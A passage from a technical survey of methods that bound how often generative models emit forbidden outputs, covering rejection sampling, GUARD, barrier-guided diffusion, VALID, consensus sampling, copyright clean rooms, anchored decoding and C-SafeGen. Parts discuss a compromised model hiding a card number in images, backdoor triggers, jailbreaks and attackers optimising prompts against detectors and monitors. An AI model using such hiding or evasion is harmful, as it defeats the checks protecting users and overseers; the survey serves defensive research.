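To set α, a developer has to estimate the starting weight of an unknown demonstrator, who must also be among the imitator's candidates. If α is too large, the imitator may drop the true demonstrator. If it is too small, the imitator considers so many candidates that almost every action is ruled out by at least one of them. In the extreme case, every action has probability zero and every policy is infinitely far from the imitator, so the system is perfectly safe but useless because it can only ask or stop.

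Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation for large models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might stand in for the plausible candidates, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities. They also accept that the method limits how far a system can surpass its demonstrators. A LessWrong commenter similarly objected that the plan stops working when someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another replied that extending rewards to new situations can be as hard as extending behaviour.

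Related methods relax some of these requirements. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent apply what it learns from a mentor to similar situations. It proves that the agent's requests for help and its total shortfall in reward both grow more slowly than time, even if some mistakes are irreversible. The shortfall can still grow without limit, so this doesn't cap the chance of one catastrophe at 10⁻¹². *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the reward pessimistic instead. Policies trained on this reward did better without a KL penalty than with one, while policies trained on an ordinary reward needed the penalty.

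*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a procedure that works with existing models if they can compute the probability of a given output. It draws an output from one of k models at random, and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all k. After R failed rounds it returns nothing. In each round, the chance of returning a forbidden output is at most the average forbidden mass of the s safest models. For example, if s is 3, R is 10, and three of five models each have a forbidden mass of 10⁻¹², the total chance is at most 10⁻¹¹, even if the other two produce only forbidden outputs. The procedure doesn't require knowing which models are safe. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies it to identify unsafe models from failed rounds and exclude them.

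Small differences between models add up over long outputs. If s is 1 and two models differ by an average of only 0.05 nats per token on a 1,000-token text, the lower probability is about e⁻⁵⁰ times the higher one, so the procedure almost never accepts the text. Models trained on much the same data may also give high probability to the same wrong outputs. If they all fill a gap in the same way, the lowest of their probabilities there is no smaller than the rest.

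## Enforcing the limit on the output

A developer who can't trust the learned distribution can leave it unchanged and add a procedure that discards, redraws or adjusts outputs before they reach users. Any guarantee about forbidden outputs then depends mainly on that procedure.

### Rejecting forbidden outputs

If a program can decide whether any given output lies in the forbidden set B, the system can keep drawing outputs until it gets one outside B. This makes the probability of a forbidden output exactly zero and preserves the relative probabilities of the permitted outputs. Each draw passes with probability 1 − q(B), so the expected number of draws is 1/(1 − q(B)).

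The flat model on [0,3] puts 1/6 of its probability in B, so it needs 1.2 draws on average to produce a permitted output. The output then has density 0.4 on [0,1.25] and on [1.75,3], and the excess loss falls from 0.405 to 0.223 nats. If a model already has a small forbidden mass, redrawing adds almost no computation, and most of the added computation comes from checking every output. If a prompt makes nearly every answer forbidden, the loop could run almost forever, so a practical system refuses after a fixed number of draws, and such prompts lead to delays and refusals.

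*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2025) calls the distribution that rejection produces the gold model. Of all distributions that give forbidden answers zero probability, it has the smallest KL divergence to the original. The paper points out that blocking forbidden tokens one step at a time gives a different distribution. Suppose a model begins its answer with "a" or "b" equally often, 99% of the continuations after "a" are forbidden, and none after "b" are. Rejecting whole answers reduces the probability of "a" to about 1%, whereas blocking tokens leaves it at 50% and makes the permitted continuations after "a" 100 times as likely as before. A dangerous string that the check wrongly permits after "a" would also become 100 times as likely, compared with about twice as likely under rejection.

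### Why training can't replace the check

Training a model to match the gold model directly would take less computation. Fine-tuning alone can't produce an exact match, because softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero. Kim and colleagues prove a more general limit for autoregressive models, which generate one token at a time. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, then for some efficient autoregressive model and some efficient check, no efficient autoregressive model matches the gold distribution exactly.

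The proof uses a model that writes a hard puzzle followed by an attempted solution, and a check that accepts only correct solutions. The gold model therefore writes only solvable puzzles. If an efficient autoregressive model had the same distribution, multiplying its token probabilities over a puzzle's text would show whether the puzzle is solvable, because the product would be positive only for solvable puzzles. That would be a fast method for a problem that has none if P ≠ NP. The theorem doesn't apply to every constraint, and it leaves open how closely a trained model can approximate the gold model.

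Their method, GUARD, combines training with rejection. It trains a proposal model a′ to approximate the gold model g, then rejects any forbidden outputs that a′ still produces. If g′ is the resulting distribution,

KL(g||a′) = KL(g||g′) − log(acceptance rate).

Suppose only one output in a million from the original model meets the constraint. Plain rejection then needs a million draws on average to get one permitted output. If training brings KL(g||a′) down to 2 nats, at least 13.5% of draws pass (e⁻²), so the average is at most 7.4 draws. Training may leave the permitted outputs with slightly wrong relative probabilities, but the 2-nat divergence limits that error too. Kim and colleagues tested GUARD on texts that had to contain particular strings and on stories that had to end happily after a sad opening. Every output met the constraint, and far more draws passed than with the original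 model.

### Steering a diffusion model away from the gap

Diffusion models build an output over many steps, so a procedure can intervene before it is finished. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) uses a barrier function h that is negative on forbidden outputs and zero or positive on permitted ones. For the two intervals, one such function is h(x) = (x − 1.5)² − 0.0625, which is negative exactly between 1.25 and 1.75.

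Sampling starts from noise, which may be forbidden, so the method adds to h an allowance just large enough to make the sum nonnegative at the start. The allowance shrinks to zero by the last step. At each step, the sampler draws its noise and then applies the smallest push that keeps the sum from falling by more than a fixed fraction of its current value. The sum therefore stays nonnegative throughout, and h is nonnegative at the end because the allowance is then zero.

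A sample that starts at 1.6 has h = −0.0525 and gets an allowance of 0.0525. As the allowance shrinks, the push moves the sample up past 1.75, while a sample that starts at 1.4 moves down past 1.25. At exactly 1.5 the slope of h is zero, so the method has no direction to push. This discontinuity at 1.5 lets the guided sampler empty the gap, which a continuous generator can't do.

The proof assumes that each push satisfies the condition exactly, but the algorithm uses a straight-line approximation to h. Gadginmath and colleagues give no general limit on the accumulated error. For the two intervals the errors are harmless, because h curves upward and its true value is never below the approximation. The barriers in their image experiments curve downward, so the errors there make violations more likely. In one experiment, which forced part of a picture to match a reference image, the largest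 error in a single step was between 5.8 and 22.7, depending on how the allowance shrank, compared with a final tolerance of 0.005.

Every finished sample in their experiments nevertheless met its constraint. The pushes added about 13% to the sampling time, and variety in the rest of the picture fell by about 10%, which they attribute to the fixed content. They generated 500 images for each of four schedules, and even 2,000 images without a violation would only put an upper limit of about 0.15% on the failure rate. A developer can catch any violations by computing h on each finished output and rejecting those where h is negative.

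The guarantee also requires h to describe the outputs that people want to forbid. Many image models run their sampling steps on a compressed code and decode it at the end, so for these models the guarantee holds only up to the decoder's error. If h is a trained network, the guarantee is only that the network classifies the output as permitted. Moving samples along the network's gradient may also push them toward outputs it misclassifies, since people construct adversarial examples in much the same way.

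### Checking a capable model against a narrow one

Nobody has a formula like h for harmful text, but one substitute is a second model that has never learned the forbidden subject. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, use one to keep a chatbot on topic, for example to stop a health assistant from helping with tax fraud. They train a small guide model G only on text about the permitted topic. G doesn't take the user's prompt as input, so the prompt can't manipulate it.

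Their algorithm, VALID, works as follows:

1. Draw an answer y from the capable model L, given the prompt x.
2. Return y if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) times G(y), where N is the number of tokens in y and k is a chosen threshold.
3. Otherwise draw again, and refuse after T failed attempts.

In any one attempt, the chance of drawing y is L(y|x), and the system returns y only if that chance is at most 2^(kN)·G(y). The chance of returning y in one attempt therefore can't exceed 2^(kN)·G(y), whether or not y passes the test. Over T attempts,

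P(the system returns y, given x) ≤ T·2^(kN)·G(y).

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the limit holds for every prompt, including one that an attacker has optimised. Suppose a 50-token answer about tax fraud has an average probability of 2⁻¹⁰ per token under the guide. With k = 3 and T = 1, the limit is 2⁻³⁵⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰⁶. If the guide gave the same answer an average of 2⁻³ per token, the limit would be 1, which excludes nothing.

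This certificate limits the probability of a single string, but the forbidden mass is the sum over all forbidden strings. If ten billion forbidden answers each have a limit of 10⁻¹⁰, the limits add up to 1. Emde and colleagues say that this sum is intractable, so they certify the worst string in a finite test set. For an example service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic answer a year, they recommend a limit of about 10⁻⁹. That would be about right as a limit on the total probability of all forbidden answers, but as a limit on each one it is enough only if there are very few of them.

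The limit on the total also gets weaker as answers get longer. For answers of N tokens, it is T·2^(kN) times the guide's forbidden mass among answers of that length. In the medical experiment, the threshold k = 5.35 best separated medical answers from others. For 50 tokens, 2^(kN) is then about 10⁸⁰, so the guide's forbidden mass would have to be below 10⁻⁹² to bring the total under 10⁻¹². Nobody could verify a mass that small.

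Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare, computing news and medical questions. With k set so that the system rejected 10% of good answers, at least 95% of the off-topic test strings had limits below 10⁻¹⁰. For medicine, they paired Llama-3-8B with a guide of 184 million parameters. To get a limit of 10⁻⁵ on every test string, the system had to reject 15% of good answers. They also ran a medical benchmark, counting a question as correct only if the model was right and the system accepted the correct answer. The score fell from 73.4% without a certificate to 66.7% at 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰.

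Errors also occur because the guide doesn't take the prompt into account. "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about tax returns, so a tax assistant might also give it to someone who asks how often to shower. Emde and colleagues add that a small guide may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. A medical guide would probably assign similar probabilities to "Take 50 mg twice a day" and "Take 5 mg twice a day". VALID is therefore suited to limiting forbidden content that is far from the permitted topic, but does little about narrow gaps within the topic.

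### Agreement among several models

Consensus sampling, described earlier, accepts a drawn output to the extent that the models giving it the lowest probabilities would also have produced it. Suppose a developer has three models, one of which is compromised. The developer assumes that at least two are safe, and so averages the two lowest probabilities for each output.

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of the two lowest |
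|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (permitted) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| B (permitted) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| C (permitted) | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| D (forbidden) | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 0.9 | 10⁻¹² |

The last column gives the probability that a single round returns each output. These probabilities add up to 0.35, so a round fails 65% of the time, and all ten rounds fail about 1.3% of the time. The ten rounds return the forbidden output with probability about 3 × 10⁻¹², although one model produces it nine times in ten. Output C never appears, because only one model can produce it. The method removes some permitted outputs along with the forbidden one, and if safe models generalize in different ways, it removes the outputs on which they differ.

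*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* also limits how much information a compromised model can hide in an answer. Over R rounds, the unsafe models can influence the output only through a choice among R + 1 possibilities, which carries at most log₂(R + 1) bits. For ten rounds that is about 3.5 bits, while a 20-digit card number requires 67 bits. The limit applies to each answer separately, so an attacker could collect more over many answers.

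In one test, one of three sources hid a card number in its images without visibly changing them, while the other two generated ordinary images. Picking a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no hidden numbers for 30 prompts, and its refusal rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12%. The test was also easy, because the source that hid the number gave probability 1 to its own image and zero to all others.

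The guarantee holds for a prompt only if enough of the models are safe on it. It therefore protects better against a hidden trigger planted in one model than against a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals) that works on all of them. Overlap is easier to get for short, constrained answers, such as yes or no, than for long free text.

### Near access-freeness and why it fell short

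Consensus sampling grew out of a method that Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed in 2023 for preventing copyright infringement. They compare a model with one trained without access to a particular work. A model is k-near access-free if, for every protected work and every prompt, it gives no output more than 2^k times the probability that the model without access gives it. Summing this bound over outputs shows that the chance of producing anything similar to the work is also at most 2^k times what it would be without access. Unlike VALID's certificate, this bound applies directly to a whole set of outputs.

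To build such a model, they split the training data in two, so that each work appears in only one half, and train a model on each half. The combined model gives each output a probability proportional to the lower of the two. If the two models' distributions overlap by a quarter, rescaling multiplies the lower probabilities by 4, so k is 2 for that prompt.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Aloni Cohen, 2026) shows that the combined model can still copy a work word for word. (This is not the Cohen who worked on pessimistic imitation.) Suppose training stores each work under a summary of its ideas, and the model returns the stored work when someone types the summary. The model trained on the half of the data containing the work then gives it probability 1, while the other model might give it 10⁻³⁰⁰. The lower of the two probabilities is 10⁻³⁰⁰ for the work and zero for every other output,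 so rescaling gives the work probability 1. The guarantee still holds, but for this prompt 2^k is 10³⁰⁰, which is too large for the guarantee to exclude anything. Consensus sampling with the same two models would almost always refuse, because it doesn't rescale.

A fixed k for all prompts doesn't solve the problem either. For any k above zero, Cohen constructs a model that satisfies the definition but lets a user recover the entire training set by asking enough questions. Each answer can reveal up to k bits, and the definition doesn't limit the total over many answers.

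### A guarantee for careful users

Cohen's replacement covers everything a user does with the model, up to the finished work. For each protected work, it compares the real situation with a "clean room", in which the developer has removed that work and everything derived from it before training. A user is β-blameless if, in each clean room, their chance of copying any work missing from that room's training data is at most β. Training is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has at most a chance κ of copying any protected work in reality.

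Cohen proves that differentially private training can meet this definition. Such training adds randomness so that including or removing one training example changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small δ. The proof also requires that no more than one training example derives from any given work. If the training data give access to N works, the guarantee holds for

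κ ≥ (e^ε·N + 1)·β + N·δ.

With ε = 5, N = 200,000 and δ = 0, reducing the risk κ to 10⁻⁹ requires a β of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, and a risk of one in ten requires a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. (Cohen gives 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻⁶ for these cases, which are larger than the formula allows.) Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹, so a risk of 10⁻⁹ looks unattainable. No one, including the user, can check a user's β.

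The method is hard to use for pretraining because it requires one example per work. Cohen thinks that collecting tens of thousands of suitable items would be expensive but feasible, and that collecting enough to pretrain a general model would be hopeless.

For forbidden content in general, comparing a model with a clean room limits only what the model learns from one document. If ten documents describe the same dangerous method, the factor e^ε becomes e^(10ε). Like filtering, the comparison also offers no protection if the model can work out the method from the remaining data.

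### A budget for departing from the safe model

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of comparison one token at a time. It combines a risky model, trained on whatever text was available, with a weaker safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each step, the system picks the distribution closest to the risky model's among those within a given KL divergence of the safe model's. This distribution is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' distributions. Any unused KL allowance carries over to later tokens. If a prompt looks memorised, the system reduces the allowance from the start, because copying tends to begin early.

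The KL divergence from the safe model over a whole text is then at most a budget K. For K = 20 nats, the smallest budget they tested for 200 tokens, a forbidden set with probability 10⁻¹² under the safe model could still reach a probability of about 74%. The guarantee is more useful against copying long passages. If the safe model has a loss of 3 nats per token on a 200-token passage, reproducing it with certainty would require a divergence of 600 nats, so a budget of 20 limits its probability to about 3.4%. Their largest budgets, up to 4,000 nats, would not limit that passage's probability.

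They also tested a version that limits the largest probability ratio instead of the average log ratio. With a budget of 20 nats, this version can raise a forbidden mass of 10⁻¹² to at most about 0.0005, so a developer worried about rare outputs would want it. For the same reduction in copying, its text was more fluent but less factually accurate.

In tests by He and colleagues, anchored decoding preserved much of the risky model's quality. They measured copying from 16 novels and chose settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the risky and safe models. With Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model and a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters, evidence supported 53% of the claims in generated biographies, compared with 9% for the safe model alone. Fluency was 4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.0 for the safe model. Generation took about 1.1 times as long. The 75% figure is an average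 reduction in measured overlap, so it doesn't show how often a particular passage comes out.

### What an imperfect detector leaves

For most harmful text, a rejection system relies on a trained detector, which makes mistakes. If the detector misses a fraction m of forbidden outputs and q(B) is small, rejection leaves a forbidden mass of about m·q(B). A detector that misses 1% would reduce a forbidden mass of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸. Reducing it to 10⁻¹² would require a detector that misses one forbidden output in a million, and measuring that miss rate would take millions of forbidden examples like those the model produces.

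If the system keeps redrawing, the approximation fails for prompts that make forbidden outputs common. In the table, the detector is assumed to miss 1% of forbidden outputs and never reject a permitted one.

| Share of forbidden answers before the check | Forbidden output if the system refuses after one failed draw | Forbidden output if it redraws until one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
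| 50% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 99.99% | 1% | 99% |

In the last row, permitted answers are so rare that most of what passes is forbidden text that the detector missed. Refusing after T attempts limits the risk for any prompt to T·m, so a lower limit on redraws is safer. This still assumes that m stays at 1%, but an attacker who can choose prompts will look for answers that the detector misses, and for those m could be close to 1.

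### Policies that no program can enforce exactly

A better detector would reduce m, but for some policies no program can be a perfect detector. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, for a model that can produce every finite string, a perfect guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A perfect guard is a program that stops everything forbidden and lets everything else through. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can determine for any string whether it is forbidden.

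If the policy is decidable, an algorithm that decides it can serve as the guard. Conversely, a perfect guard would give an algorithm for deciding the policy. The algorithm would search through prompts and random choices until the model produces the given string, then check whether the guard blocks it. If the policy is undecidable, every guard is therefore wrong about infinitely many strings, and a guard that blocks every forbidden string must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

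A policy is decidable if an algorithm can always tell whether an output violates it, as with a list of banned phrases. A policy that forbids every false statement of arithmetic and no true one is undecidable, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem. So is one that forbids exactly the programs that would ever perform a harmful action, since a program might run for any length of time before performing one.

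The theorem applies to few practical policies as they stand. Deployed models have a maximum output length, so they can produce only finitely many strings, and a list of the forbidden ones would in principle be a perfect guard. Amer and colleagues note that for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can construct these guards for every length, but this doesn't rule out a guard for one particular system. A ban on programs that do harm within an hour is decidable, because one can run the program for an hour in isolation. The first difficulty with "Don't help anyone build a weapon" is defining which strings it forbids.

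The theorem also doesn't weight strings by their probability, so it sets no lower limit on the forbidden mass. Amer and colleagues show that for any distribution over outputs and any error probability above zero, some guard blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones with less than that probability. The guard passes only the permitted strings on a large finite list. Such a list would be useless for a language model, because most of the model's long outputs are new, but the guard's existence shows that undecidability doesn't rule out a forbidden mass below 10⁻¹².

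For a model that runs programs, they recommend watching actions instead of judging text in advance. If the harmful actions are on a fixed list, and a monitor sees every action before it happens and can stop it, the monitor can enforce the policy exactly without predicting what the program will do. But if the harm lies in a message the program sends, the monitor has to judge the message, and the original difficulty returns.

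### Certificates based on test prompts

Even when nobody can write down the forbidden set, a developer can measure how often a complete system fails. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) combines such a measurement with a method that checks an answer while the model writes it. A guard model scores each completed claim, which usually ends at a full stop or a line break. If the guard model rates the claim too risky, the system goes back to the end of the previous claim and tries again. This took under five seconds per answer, compared with over 40 seconds for generating ten complete answers and keeping the safest.

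To obtain the certificate, the developer runs the system on n test prompts and averages the guard's risk scores, which lie between 0 and 1. Standard inequalities then give an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the true average risk. If every score is zero, the limit at 95% confidence is about 3/n, the same as the rule of three, so with 500 prompts the limit can't be lower than about 0.6%. Kang and colleagues set a target of 10% in one experiment, and the measured risk stayed below it in every setting they tested.

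Kang and colleagues word their theorem as a limit on the risk for a prompt, but their proof bounds the average risk over prompts drawn from the test distribution. A single prompt can therefore have a risk of 100% without contradicting the certificate. They warn that new kinds of question or attack after release may make the system less safe than the certificate suggests. Their tests included prompts with optimised jailbreak text, but an attacker can optimise new text against the finished system.

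The certificate also limits only the risk that the guard model measures. In the general method, the same guard filters the claims and scores the finished answers, so a kind of harm it doesn't detect passes the filter and is then scored as safe. More test prompts would tighten the limit without revealing that error. To find it, people or an independently built detector would have to check the answers that passed.
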